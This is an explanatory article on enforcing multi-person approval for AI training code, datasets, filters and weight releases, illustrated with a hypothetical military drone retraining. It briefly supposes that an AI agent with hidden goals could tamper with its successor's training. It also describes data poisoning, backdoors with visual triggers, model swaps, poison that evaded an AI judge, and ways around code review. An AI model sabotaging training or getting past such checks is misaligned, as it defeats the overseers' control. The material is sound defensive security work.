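# Technically enforced quorum approval for AI training jobs, datasets and weight releases

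## The training pipeline and what it takes to make dual approval unskippable

Quorum approval for AI training is a security practice that requires several authorized people to agree to a change to an AI model before it goes ahead. Many organizations have such a rule on paper. It becomes a technical control when the computers that store the data, run the training and load the finished model do not proceed until they have checked the approvals. The idea is older than machine learning, and since 2023 an AI company, a think tank and the US Department of Defense have each proposed a version of it for AI systems.

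### From code to a running model

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. They write a program that goes through many examples and adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, until its outputs fit the examples. The model's behavior therefore depends on everything that went into that process, and there are many points where someone could add something.

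In a hypothetical example, an air force has a model that spots military vehicles in drone video. The model performs badly over snow, so the air force retrains it.

The *code* comes first, meaning the training program and the scripts around it. Next the air force gathers *raw data*, in this case thousands of hours of winter video from its own drones and a contractor. Filtering programs remove duplicates, damaged files and anything that looks suspicious, leaving the *filtered dataset*. Annotators attach *labels* such as "tank", "truck" or "ambulance" to the frames, and the model learns to give these labels as answers. An engineer chooses the *settings*, such as how large each adjustment to the weights should be. Training rarely starts from nothing, so the engineer also picks a *starting checkpoint*, a saved copy of earlier weights. The air force would probably use last year's model.

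All of this goes into the *training job*. A scheduler, the software that assigns a computing cluster's machines to jobs, starts the job, and the weights then change at every step for hours or weeks. When the job finishes, it writes the *new weights* to a set of large files. In the *evaluation*, testers run these weights on video that was not used in training. If the scores satisfy the testers, someone carries out the *release* by copying the weights to the server from which the drones fetch updates. The *running system* is the drone with those weights loaded, together with the software that feeds video to the model and acts on its output.

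A single person with the right access can do harm at any of these stages. An annotator can mislabel the vehicles of one army. An engineer can loosen a filter, or start from a checkpoint that someone has tampered with. An attacker can also bypass the whole pipeline. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a "model swap" attack, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate weights with those of the poisoned model. Cruder tampering, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise to them, tends to show up in the developer's own records of how well each checkpoint performed.

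Dual approval matters particularly to armed forces because retraining can change how their weapons behave without any order to the units in the field. An order has an author and a recipient, whom an inquiry can question afterwards. If 400 drones run the same weights, one release can change what all of them treat as a tank, while the crews, standing orders and rules of engagement stay the same. Such changes can be routine. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) notes that AI systems may change while in operation, through new training data or additional models. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical hostile change, in which a drone with a hidden backdoor works normally, including in testing, until it sees a certain visual marker on the battlefield and fails to engage.

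### The basic terms

Five terms recur in every mechanism for enforcing approval.

- *Dual control* is a rule that a sensitive action needs the agreement of two authorized people. Example: an engineer asks to start a retraining job, and it does not start until a colleague agrees.
- A *quorum*, written k-of-n, means that any k approvals out of n authorized approvers are enough and fewer are not. Example: under a 3-of-5 rule, any three of five named officers can release new weights, and no two of them can.
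- A *digest* is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Example: with the common function SHA-256, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.
- A *digital signature* is a value made with a private key, which shows that the key's holder approved an exact piece of data. Example: a data officer signs the digest of the winter dataset with the key on her smart card, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it.
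- An *attestation* is a signed statement about an artifact. Example: a cluster signs the statement that a given weights file came out of job 118, and that job 118 read the dataset with a given digest.

### A written rule and an enforced one

Suppose the air force's policy requires two people to approve every training dataset. An engineer with administrator rights, who may be hurried or malicious, adds a new folder of video without approval, and nothing blocks it. An auditor may notice months later, but by then drones have been flying for weeks with a model trained on that video.

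An enforced rule relies on an enforcement point, a system that checks for the required approvals and refuses the action when they are missing. This might be the code repository, the scheduler, or the drone itself. An enforcement point with a gap gives roughly the same protection as a written rule, plus some false confidence. Six conditions must hold to prevent such gaps. Several have counterparts in SP 800-53, the catalog of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

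1. Every route to the action passes through the enforcement point. A repository that demands two reviews protects nothing if an engineer can log in to the training machine and edit the file there. This is probably the hardest condition to meet, since computing clusters collect side doors: maintenance accounts, debugging sessions, restores from backup.

2. Each approval names an exact digest. If reviewers approve "the winter dataset", the requester can add 300 clips after they have looked, and the approval still appears to fit. If they sign the digest, the altered dataset has a different digest and no approval exists for it. NIST similarly advises organizations to consider verifying authorized programs by signature or hash, either before the programs run or at system startup.

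3. The approvers are different people, and the system can tell. One person with two accounts must not count twice. Nor must an administrator who can reset a colleague's password and sign in under that name, which is why a physical key or smart card is safer than a password alone. An AI agent that works under an engineer's login is, for the purpose of counting, that engineer. Two agents running the same weights probably ought to count as one as well, because a defect in one is a defect in both.

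4. Approvals expire, and each works only once. A usable approval states the action, the digest, the destination, an expiry time and a serial number that never recurs. Otherwise somebody can take last spring's genuine approval of an older model and use it to put that model back on the drones, along with flaws that testers have found since.

5. A missing check means refusal. If the service that verifies signatures crashes and the scheduler goes on starting jobs, an attacker only has to crash the service. NIST's strict setting for software, control CM-7(5), is "deny-all, permit-by-exception": nothing runs unless it is on the list. The price is that a fault in the checking system also stops legitimate work.

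6. Changing the rules takes a quorum too. An administrator who can edit a 2 into a 1 in a configuration file holds all the power that the rule should have removed. The same goes for whoever can add a name to the list of approvers or replace the enforcement software. NIST's control AC-3(3) bars users from changing the rules that govern access, but it also allows an organization to exempt chosen users, and an exempt user is a way round the quorum.

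Suppose an attacker takes over one engineer's account and submits a retraining job with altered labels. The enforcement point computes the labels' digest and finds no approvals for it. The attacker can approve the job from the stolen account, but the rule requires two approvals. An approval from last month does not help because it has expired and is for a different digest. The attacker cannot lower the threshold alone because that also requires a quorum. Disabling the verification service stops all jobs, including this one. The remaining option is to reach the training machine by a path that bypasses the scheduler. If such a path exists, the other five conditions cannot stop the attack.

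### Which threats this stops

The design is aimed at a single point of betrayal or failure, which can take several forms.

The first is a malicious insider. Banerjee and Aarne consider poisoned training data the main way to attack a model. The early, general phase of training draws largely on public text, they note, while most of the data in later phases is private. Poisoning private data generally requires inside access, and an insider can also study the filters and write examples that get past them. They call for special scrutiny of executives, who often have authority to override security controls and can pass off unusual access as a business need. The sixth condition matters most against an executive.

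A stolen account gives an outsider the same access. *AI Integrity* opens with a scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives use phishing emails to obtain the credentials of several engineers at an AI company and learn how its data filters work. They then flood public code repositories with material that will pass the filters. Quorum approval would keep one stolen account from changing a dataset or a filter, but the operatives only needed to read the filters, which approval rules for changes do not prevent. They also held several accounts, enough to meet a small quorum if those engineers were approvers.

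An AI agent with valid credentials is the newest case. Companies use models to write code and carry out research, including research on the next model, so an agent may well have permission to edit a dataset or submit a job. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a model with goals its developers did not intend could tamper with the training of its successor. Quorum approval helps without anyone having to work out why the agent made a request. The request waits for approval from people whose credentials the agent does not hold, whether the cause is a hidden goal, a malicious instruction in a file it read, or an ordinary mistake.

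A two-person rule is not designed to stop collusion. If two approvers agree to poison a model, their signatures will be valid and the enforcement point will let the job run. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder to arrange, which lowers the risk without removing it.

Dual approval also doesn't protect against careless approval, which is likely to be much more common. A reviewer who signs whatever a trusted colleague sends adds no protection. Even a careful reviewer may have little chance of spotting poisoned data. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They calculate that for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, an attacker might have to plant only about 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of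 the total, even if a filter caught 99.9% of the poison. The calculation assumes that the number of documents needed stays the same far beyond the sizes tested, which is uncertain. But the estimate would have to be far too low before two people could find the poison by looking through samples. The report also describes an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples got past an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked. Two honest people could sign such a dataset, and their signatures would prove only that it was the dataset they saw.

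### Where the idea comes from

NIST SP 800-53 calls the rule dual authorization, or two-person control, and covers it mainly in two controls. AC-3(2) covers actions. An organization lists its sensitive commands, and the system executes them only after two authorized people approve. CM-5(4) covers changes to selected system components and information. It fits machine learning better and is more demanding, because both people must have the expertise to judge whether the change correctly implements what the organization approved. Both are also accountable for the change. These requirements at least address careless approval, although no enforcement point can measure whether a person understood what they signed. Under AC-3(2), NIST cautions organizations to weigh the risk of waiting for a second person when safety requires an immediate response. Other controls apply dual authorization to audit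 records, the deletion of backups and the wiping of storage media, all of which an intruder might use to hide evidence.

NIST wrote these controls for information systems in general and leaves each organization to decide what they apply to. In *Frontier Model Security* (25 July 2023), Anthropic called two-party control necessary for advanced AI and said it should cover all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most capable models. It gave as examples vaults that open only with two people's keys, and multi-party review in food and medical manufacturing and in financial technology. In the arrangement Anthropic described, nobody has standing access to critical production systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic said it was putting this into practice and argued that small laboratories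 could do so too.

Of the six conditions, the arrangement is strong on expiry and weaker on exactness. The coworker approves a person's access for, say, two hours, not a change to any particular file. During that time the person can change whatever the access permits. Time-limited access is a good way to close off ways around the approval process, but a reviewer who wants to control what goes into a model still has to sign the exact files.

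Anthropic also held that producing and deploying a model is "almost identical" to building and deploying software, so existing standards for secure software, including the supply-chain framework SLSA, would largely carry over. Banerjee and Aarne are less comfortable with the comparison, because a reviewer can read a suspicious change to a program, whereas poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the weights. The weights also change so often while a job is running that there is no stable digest to check them against. Both positions seem partly right. Methods for establishing a file's identity and who approved it carry over to models, but a reviewer mostly can't understand a change to a model by reading it.

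*AI Integrity* makes the most detailed case for applying quorum approval to the inputs of training. It covers secret or unauthorized changes to AI systems, which it divides into sabotage, where the attacker makes a model worse, and subversion, where the model ends up serving the attacker. It calls for multi-party authorization before a model goes into production, when anyone modifies a dataset, and when anyone updates the algorithms that filter data. For production, it also calls for an independent check that the deployed model matches the authorized checkpoint, and a log of who approved the model and what testing was done. The filters are the least obvious of the three and arguably the most valuable to include, since a person who weakens a filter can poison a model without touching its training data.

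The paper does not specify how many approvers there should be. It treats approval as part of infrastructure security, which is one of four complementary defenses. The others are auditing data, testing finished models, and "AI control", which means monitoring and restricting a model in use on the assumption that somebody may have compromised it. The paper rates all four as significantly underdeveloped and acknowledges that many infrastructure measures slow work down enough to deter companies. Its recommendations to the US government include exercises in which expert teams attack AI companies' defenses, and a voluntary NIST standard that would include multi-party authorization. The standard would have three levels, ranging from defense against groups of about ten professionals with up to $1 million to defense against a state that commits 1,000 people and close to $1 billion.

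### What US defense rules ask for

The Department of Defense's July 2025 tailoring guide comes closest to an official request for dual control over military AI. For the development phase, it lists CM-5(4), dual authorization for changes, as a security priority for both AI models and the infrastructure they run on. The department's concern there is intruders who add data to a training set, alter its labels, or corrupt the learning process.

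The guide is advisory, however, and system owners decide which of the listed controls are appropriate and feasible. It also does not apply to systems already in operation. For deployment and use, the department lists only the parent control CM-5, which restricts who may make changes but does not require two people, so the guide no longer suggests dual authorization when new weights reach a weapon. It does not list AC-3(2) for any phase. Among the access controls for models, the department chose AC-3(4) over the stricter AC-3(3). Under AC-3(4), a user with access may be able to pass on privileges or change the access rules. A program could therefore follow the guide fully and still let one administrator turn off the second approval.

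Congress addressed AI security in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to establish a department-wide AI security policy. The policy has to address model tampering and set standards to protect AI systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". A report on current practices and gaps was due by 31 August 2026. Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires a security framework for contractors that covers insider threats and data poisoning and applies to most of the training pipeline: source code, weights, training data and evaluation software.

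Neither section mentions dual authorization or approval by more than one person. Section 1513 could still lead to such a requirement, because it tells the department to draw on NIST's 800 series as far as feasible, and that series includes the two dual-authorization controls. But the same section requires the Secretary to weigh the benefits of any requirement against how much it would slow AI development, and two-person approval is easy to oppose on those grounds. Section 1533 also calls for a department-wide framework for assessing AI models by June 2027, including security requirements, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

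Other decisions in 2026 have favored speed. In January the department, now also called the Department of War, issued an AI strategy under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Section 1513 is supposed to reach contractors through the defense acquisition rules and the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which certifies contractors' security, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026). On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that certification program, which had been due to begin in November, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports. The draft provisions for fiscal year 2027 that LawAI, a legal research institute, highlights concern autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities.

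## Two-person review of training code

Code is the easiest part of the training pipeline to put under enforced dual approval, because software companies have practiced it for years and a reviewer can usually read what changed. Engineers keep code in a version control system, usually Git. Each saved version of the files is a *commit*, which Git identifies by a digest. A *branch* is a named pointer to the newest commit in a line of work, and the branch a team uses for its real jobs is usually called "main". *Merging* a change means adding it to that branch. In *Deploying Code*, a chapter of a Google book on secure systems, Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues treat code review as a form of multi-party authorization because it prevents anyone from submitting a change alone.

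### The SLSA Source Track

The main public standard here is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a set of guidelines that an industry group maintains under the Linux Foundation. It has separate tracks for different parts of software production, each with numbered levels. SLSA's *Source* describes the Source Track, which covers how code gets into a repository. This track has four levels, and each includes the ones below it.

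- Level 1: the organization keeps its code in a version control system, so that every version has a fixed identifier.
- Level 2: the history of a branch stays intact, and the platform that hosts the code issues tamper-resistant records of who changed what and when. Nobody can rewrite the branch to hide a commit.
- Level 3: the platform enforces the organization's own rules for protected branches, such as "all tests must pass", and records that it did so.
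- Level 4: two trusted persons agree to every change on a protected branch before it goes in.

An author the organization trusts counts as one of the two people, so Level 4 usually requires one other reviewer. If the organization doesn't trust the author, two trusted people have to review the change.

In version 0.1, an early draft with a single set of levels, SLSA's *Requirements* placed two-person review at the highest level, alongside build rules such as building software with no network access. An organization that reviewed every change but could not meet the build rules got no credit for the reviews. Version 1.0 split the levels into tracks and kept only the Build Track, which covers how finished software was built from its source. SLSA deferred the source requirements, including two-person review, because they were likely to change.

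Two-person review was also controversial, according to a blog post by three contributors to SLSA. It is one of the first controls that companies switch on, but it may be very hard for a project with a single maintainer to adopt. The contributors brought it back because it was the strongest defense against many ways of slipping bad code into a repository, and they made it the highest level so that one-person projects could still reach the first three. They also suggested that reviewers focus on security rather than variable names. SLSA (2025) released the result as version 1.2 in November.

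The standard's format for platforms to certify a commit's level has values for Levels 0 to 3 but not yet for Level 4. A buyer who wants machine-readable proof of two-party review therefore has to rely on an extra property whose meaning the supplier defines.

### A reward function from proposal to merge

Suppose the air force also uses reinforcement learning to train the program that steers its drones. The program flies in a simulator, a short piece of code called the *reward function* scores each flight, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The drone earns 1 point for every second it keeps a vehicle in view and loses 100 points if it enters the airspace over a hospital. Operators complain that it gives up pursuits too early, so an engineer, Ana, proposes cutting the penalty from 100 points to 10.

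The platform rejects direct writes to main, so Ana creates a branch from its latest commit, edits one line, signs the new commit with her key and opens a proposal to merge it. Her colleague Ben sees the old line next to the new one. SLSA requires the platform to show reviewers clearly what accepting a change would do, so a notice that the file has changed would not be enough.

The edit deletes one zero, cutting the penalty for crossing the hospital's airspace from 100 to 10. Ben calculates the effect. If crossing keeps a vehicle in view for 30 more seconds, the drone would score 30 − 100 = −70 under the old penalty and 30 − 10 = 20 under the new one, so training would teach it to cross. Ben rejects the change. Ana leaves the penalty at 100 and instead shrinks a buffer zone in which the drone loses points for coming close, and Ben approves that version.

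Someone using Ana's account could now put the 10 back and merge. SLSA prevents this by requiring approval of the final revision, so somebody also has to review anything the author changes during the review. Approval also holds only for one context, typically one repository and one branch. An attacker who makes a private copy of the repository and gets a friend to approve the change there still needs a new review to bring it to main.

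Ana can also hide a bad change in her branch's history. Her branch might contain one commit that sets the penalty to 10 and a second that restores it to 100. The net difference is zero, so Ben sees nothing wrong. But after an ordinary merge, both commits are part of main's history, and a training cluster that accepts any commit "reachable from main" will accept the bad one by its identifier. SLSA describes an optional extra control called squashing, in which the platform turns the difference Ben reviewed into one new commit and leaves out Ana's intermediate commits.

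When Ana merges, the platform checks that two different trusted people have agreed to this version and that main moves forward from its previous commit. It then issues a signed provenance attestation, which records how the commit reached main and which rules the platform enforced, and a signed summary attestation, which gives the commit's digest and SLSA level. The cluster can check both before running the code.

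The final-revision rule is hard to follow in busy repositories. If a team merges 60 changes an hour, the main branch changes about once a minute, and any review is out of date before it ends. SLSA allows a workaround in which the platform collects approved changes on a buffer branch and merges them together. No human has approved the combined version, so the platform has to attest that it contains the approved changes and nothing else. This is reasonable for most software but riskier for reward functions, where individually harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose one engineer doubles the points for tracking from 30 to 60, and another halves the hospital penalty from 100 to 50. With only the first change, the crossing scores 60 − 100 = −40 points, and with only the second, it scores 30 − 50 = −20. With both, it scores 60 − 50 = 10.

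An administrator can still bypass review by disabling the rule for a while, for example to get an urgent fix in. SLSA then requires the record of continuous enforcement to start again from a later commit, so anyone who checks can see that the control lapsed. But the code added during the lapse may never have been reviewed, and it is still in the files that the cluster runs. Level 4 also doesn't cover commits made before an organization adopted it, and an old training repository may contain years of them.

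### Moving the check from the platform to signatures

So far, Ana and Ben have relied on the hosting platform to apply the rules honestly. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) explains that *branch protection*, the platform setting that requires reviews, is in effect a row in the platform's database. Copies of the repository do not include it. An administrator can turn it off just long enough to push a commit, and the only trace is in a log that the same platform keeps.

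Attackers have used this weakness. In 2018, an attacker took over the GitHub organization of Gentoo, a version of Linux, after an administrator reused a leaked password. The attacker removed the legitimate developers and pushed commits that would delete users' files. Those commits stayed in place for eight to ten hours. In 2021, somebody pushed two malicious commits to the server of the programming language PHP under the names of two well-known developers. The project's investigation suggested that the server had been compromised rather than either developer's account.

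*Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) presents gittuf, an open-source system that replaces trust in the platform with signatures stored in the repository. For Ana's change, it would work as follows.

1. A signed policy file lists the trusted keys and the rules, for example "two of Ana, Ben and Chloe for main". Changing the policy can itself require signatures from several of the repository's owners.
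2. Ben signs an approval containing three things: the name of the branch, the commit it points to now, and the digest of the complete set of files as they will stand after the merge. He signs the digest of the files because the new commit's own digest depends on when Ana creates it, which he cannot know yet.
3. Ana merges and signs an entry in a log, stating that main now points to the new commit. Each entry contains the digest of the entry before it, so removing or reordering entries breaks the chain.
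4. Anyone with a copy of the repository can replay the log. For each entry, their software finds the policy in force at the time and checks that enough authorized people signed and that the files match what they approved.

Naming the current commit in step 2 prevents an attacker from reusing an old approval to return main to an old reward function. But if someone else's change lands first, Ben has to sign again because main has moved.

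An attacker who controls the platform can still add a commit and a log entry, but cannot produce Ana's and Ben's signatures. Yelgundhalli and colleagues examined seven past attacks on source code, including those on PHP and Gentoo, and concluded that gittuf would have protected against all of them. They did not test this in a live trial, but the reasoning is fairly simple, because in each case the attacker got past the platform or took over an account on it without having the developers' signing keys. They measured that gittuf added less than 4% to storage in the repositories of Git and of Kubernetes, a large system for managing computing clusters. Checking 1,000 changes to Kubernetes against rules for individual folders took just under seven minutes.

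gittuf detects violations more than it prevents them. A compromised platform can accept a bad commit, after which any honest developer's copy flags it and that developer can restore the last valid version. For ordinary software this may be soon enough. Restoring the code does nothing, however, for weights that a cluster has already trained with it, so the cluster needs to run the check itself before the job starts.

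A cluster is also more vulnerable than a developer to a hostile platform that keeps serving an old version of the repository with valid signatures. The designers left this attack out of scope and expect developers, who discuss their changes with each other, to notice it almost at once. A cluster that fetches code automatically lacks that safeguard and could train for weeks on an outdated reward function unless the job request names the exact commit.

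gittuf gives full protection only if every developer on the repository uses it. When someone clicks the merge button on a platform's website, the platform creates the merge, but it has no key that the policy recognizes. The project has built a gittuf app for GitHub that records reviewers' approvals and merges as attestations, but *gittuf a signed log for git refs* still described the merge itself as a gap in June 2026. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* reports that gittuf has reached its beta milestone, and Bloomberg has been piloting it. A military program could adopt it now for a small repository of reward functions and training settings, which would probably be easier than adopting it for everything its engineers write.

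### Changes that escape a meaningful review

SLSA lets an organization give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception to merge changes into a Level 4 branch without two-party review. Its examples are Dependabot, which updates the outside libraries a project uses, and programs that move code between repositories. The definition requires that no one person be able to influence the robot's identity or code.

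The exception is hard to reconcile with the threat list in the same version of SLSA, which calls for two people to review all changes, "even changes authored by robots", and describes an attacker who takes over an exempt robot to submit malicious code. The list also warns against exceptions in general. In one example, a company exempts documentation files from review, and an attacker submits a malicious program named help.md. The stricter reading seems right for training code, because a robot that updates the image-loading library can change what a model learns from every image, and the update may be only one line in the repository.

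Other changes are hard for reviewers to read. SLSA requires a readable diff for plain text but only recommends one for other file types. Machine-learning repositories contain many such files, including saved arrays, sample images and small checkpoints for tests. Notebooks, which many researchers use to mix code with charts and results, are technically text, but rerunning one after changing a single line of code can alter thousands of lines of stored output. A generated configuration may run to 20,000 lines that no one will read. In such cases, both people can approve a change in good faith and still have checked almost none of its content.

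A team can reduce the problem by stripping stored output from notebooks before review. For generated configuration files, the team can review the short program that produces the file, then have a separate machine regenerate the file and compare digests. Binary files are harder to review, so the best rule is probably to keep them out of the code repository. Configurations deserve the same care as code, but Spradlin and colleagues observe that engineers who would never build a product from unreviewed code may deploy an unreviewed configuration without hesitation.

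The best-known example of an unreadable file doing damage is the backdoor in xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported it that March after noticing that remote logins were using too much processing power. The attacker had hidden most of the backdoor in the public repository, inside binary files that passed for test data (Momjian, 2024, *Security lessons from liblzma*). The change to the build instructions that activated it was only in the release package, the archive that the project published for download, so building xz from the repository would not have triggered it (Freund, 2024).

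Two-person review might have failed against both halves of the xz backdoor. A reviewer of the first half would have seen a commit called "Tests: Update two test files" and meaningless bytes. The second half was not in the repository, so no one reviewing the repository could have seen it. Training code relies on dozens of outside libraries, which clusters often install as ready-made packages, and a repository's SLSA level does not cover them. A separate track for such dependencies is still in development. Building every package from reviewed source, with a signed record of the build, would have exposed the mismatch between xz's repository and its released package, and that is the purpose of the Build Track.

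A readable diff may still hide a deliberate flaw in code that looks harmless. SLSA lists this, collusion and careless approval among the threats it does not address.

### AI as author and reviewer

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI model cannot supply either of the two approvals at Level 4. If a coding agent submits a change under its own account, two humans have to review it. If Ana submits the agent's code as her own, she counts as one of the two and only Ben has to review it, even if she has barely read it. Teams that want to move quickly therefore have a reason to put a human name on an agent's work. A simple remedy is to require two reviewers besides the submitter for any change that an agent mostly wrote, though this relies on engineers to declare the agent's role.

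An organization could exempt an agent's changes from human review by classing the agent as a trusted robot. That would be hard to justify under the definition, because anyone who can give the agent instructions can influence what it submits.

Companies do use models in code review. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the security measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure, it required additional reviews on some changes, made signed commits mandatory and assigned critical files to specific teams. To keep work moving, it also used Claude "to augment our review of routine code changes", especially for less sensitive files. Claude made it more efficient to re-review minor updates to changes that people had already approved.

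"Augment" could mean that Claude advises a human who still decides, or that Claude's approval is sometimes enough. The difference matters most for those minor updates. Putting the 10 back in Ana's reward function after Ben's approval would be a minor update in size, but SLSA's final-revision rule is meant to prevent it. If Claude alone cleared such updates, the process would not meet Level 4. Anthropic designed these measures mainly to prevent the theft of weights, and its description does not mention reward functions or other training code.

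The argument for counting a model as the second reviewer is mostly about volume. Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, so requiring a human to review each one will lead either to long queues or to cursory approvals. A model reads every line of a 20,000-line configuration without tiring. Vendors already use speed as a selling point. JFrog's *The Secret Sauce of SLSA* says automated policy gates can replace manual approval queues and let engineers ship code "at agent speed". However, such gates check that the required evidence exists; they don't judge whether a reward function is wise.

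The objections to using a model as a reviewer concern independence and responsibility. A copy of the model that wrote a change is hardly independent, since it shares the author's defects. An author can plant text in the code that steers the reviewing model, and can privately try variations until one passes, which would be risky with a colleague. A robot account with review rights can also give whoever controls it a second vote, so SLSA suggests barring robots from reviewing or requiring more human reviews. Nobody can hold a model accountable for its approval, whereas NIST's dual-authorization control for changes requires both people to be accountable for theirs.

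gittuf does not settle the question, since it identifies people and robots alike by their keys. A policy that lists Ana, Ben and a review model under a two-signature rule would let Ana and the model change main together. Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether to allow that.

For code that shapes a weapon's behavior, the objections look stronger. But a team can get most of the benefit of AI review without counting the model as one of the two people. SLSA's Level 3 lets an organization enforce its own checks. One of these can be a model that examines every change and can block a merge but not approve one. In the hospital example, the model could run the simulator with the old and new penalties and report that the drone now crosses the protected airspace. Ben would see that result before deciding, and the change would still need his approval.

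## Signed and versioned datasets

A quorum can't review ten terabytes of video as thoroughly as a one-line change to a reward function. It can still approve exactly which data a training job may use, so that nobody can alter the data afterwards without new approvals. This requires a single digest of the whole dataset that people can sign.

### One digest for ten terabytes

Suppose the air force's winter video and its labels take up 10 terabytes. Engineers split them into 10,000 files of about a gigabyte each, called *shards*. Software computes the SHA-256 digest of every shard and combines the digests in a *Merkle tree*. It joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, which turns 10,000 digests into 5,000, then repeats the process with the new digests. If a round has an odd number of digests, the unpaired one moves up a level by itself. After 14 rounds a single digest is left, the *root*,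 which the approvers sign. Changing one pixel in one shard changes that shard's digest, then the digest of its pair, and so on up to the root.

With a tree, a machine can check one shard without having the other 9,999. Before reading shard 6,204, for example, a training machine computes the shard's digest and combines it with the digest of shard 6,203 to get the digest of the pair. It combines that with the digest of the neighboring pair, then the neighboring group of four, and so on up to the root, which it compares with the signed one. This takes one extra digest per level, or 14 digests (448 bytes) in total. The tree has 14 levels because 13 would cover only 2^13 = 8,192 shards, while 14 cover up to 16,384. To get a different shard past this check, an attacker would need a second file with the same SHA-256 digest, which nobody is known to have found for any file.

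For 10,000 shards, a plain signed list of digests would work almost as well as a Merkle tree, since the list is only 320 kilobytes. The tree is more useful when an organization wants to check single documents. A list of digests for a billion documents would be 32 gigabytes, while the tree's proof for any one of them is 30 digests, less than a kilobyte.

Machines should check each shard as they read it. If a cluster verifies the dataset only once, before a three-week training run, anyone who can write to the storage has three weeks to swap a shard that has already passed. Repeating the checks takes little compute. A processor core that hashes a gigabyte per second would get through all 10 terabytes in under three hours, and the work divides easily among machines.

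The root fixes the data but not how the training program uses it. Developers usually draw on their sources in set proportions. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a guide from an industry group, gives the example of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who raises the forums' share to 50% changes what the model learns without altering any shard, so the coalition wants developers to record the proportions cryptographically too. The proportions belong in the run manifest, the file of digests and settings that approvers sign for each job.

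The Coalition for Secure AI also warns that a compromised software package could silently modify training data. If the package does this in memory, after the machine has checked the shard, every digest still matches, and only controls on the code can prevent the modification.

### From one version to the next

Datasets change often. Suppose a quorum has approved version 7 of the winter dataset, and an engineer, Chloe, wants to add video from a new camera and remove some damaged files.

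1. Chloe writes 40 new shards to write-once storage, which accepts new files but doesn't let anyone overwrite or delete existing ones before a set date. Version 7 stays as it was.
2. Software builds a tree for version 8 from the 40 new shards and the 9,988 old ones that Chloe is keeping. It also lists the differences: 40 shards added, 12 removed.
3. Two of the three data officers examine those 52 shards, where the new ones came from and what processing they went through. Each officer signs a short record with the version number, the new root and the root of version 7.
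4. The training machines accept version 8 once they have both signatures. If it turns out to be bad, a quorum can withdraw it and return to version 7.

Datasets need both signatures and write-once storage. If an intruder overwrites a signed shard, the training machine can detect the change and reject the shard, but without write-once storage the original is lost. The loss stops the training job and may also destroy the evidence of what earlier models were trained on. Write-once storage protects the originals, but unless versions are also signed, anyone with access can add a poisoned new one. Besides approval by several people, Banerjee and Aarne recommend write-once storage, copies in separate locations and regular re-hashing of the stored data.

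The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with other American agencies and counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organizations sign the original data, keep an append-only record of changes, and store even a cropped or resized image as a new entry. A training run should verify the database's certificate when it opens the data. If the check fails, the organization should abort the run and audit the whole database.

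Under the guidance, whoever makes a revision should sign it. The signature identifies that person afterwards but doesn't stop them from acting alone, so an air force that wants dual control has to require a second one itself.

Write-once storage also conflicts with the need to delete data. The NSA accepts that organizations may have to remove material that is no longer relevant. A contractor's license can also expire, or a privacy law can require deletion. The tree lets the air force delete a shard but keep its digest, so the signed record of version 7 remains valid and anyone who later produces a copy of the shard can prove it is genuine. Without a copy, nobody can examine what the shard contained, so deletion should probably require a quorum.

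### Why filters need the same approval

If approvers sign only the filtered dataset, they approve whatever the filter let through. Suppose a small model scores each clip from 0 to 1 for signs of tampering, and the pipeline discards everything above 0.5. An engineer who raises the threshold to 0.9 may let in thousands of suspicious clips. The resulting shards still have a valid root, and two honest officers may well sign it.

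Approvers therefore need to sign the filter's code, its settings and, where the filter is itself a model, its weights. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two attacks. In an "algorithm swap", the attacker replaces the filter with a less accurate one, which a signed digest of the filter is enough to prevent. In an "algorithm degradation" attack, the attacker interferes with the filter's development, for example by poisoning its training data. A digest of the finished filter does not prevent this, so the filter's training data has to go through the same approval as the air force's video.

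Once a quorum has approved both the raw data and the filter, a second machine can run the filter again and compare roots. If they match, the filtered dataset came from those two inputs. Ordinary code usually gives the same output every time, but a large model running on graphics processors may not, because tiny rounding differences can move a clip's score from 0.4999 to 0.5001. One solution is to store the scores, rerun the cutoff on them exactly, and have the second machine recompute a sample of the scores to check that they match within a small tolerance.

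None of this shows that the filter works. To test it, Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples known to be malicious. If the samples get through, someone may have compromised the filter.

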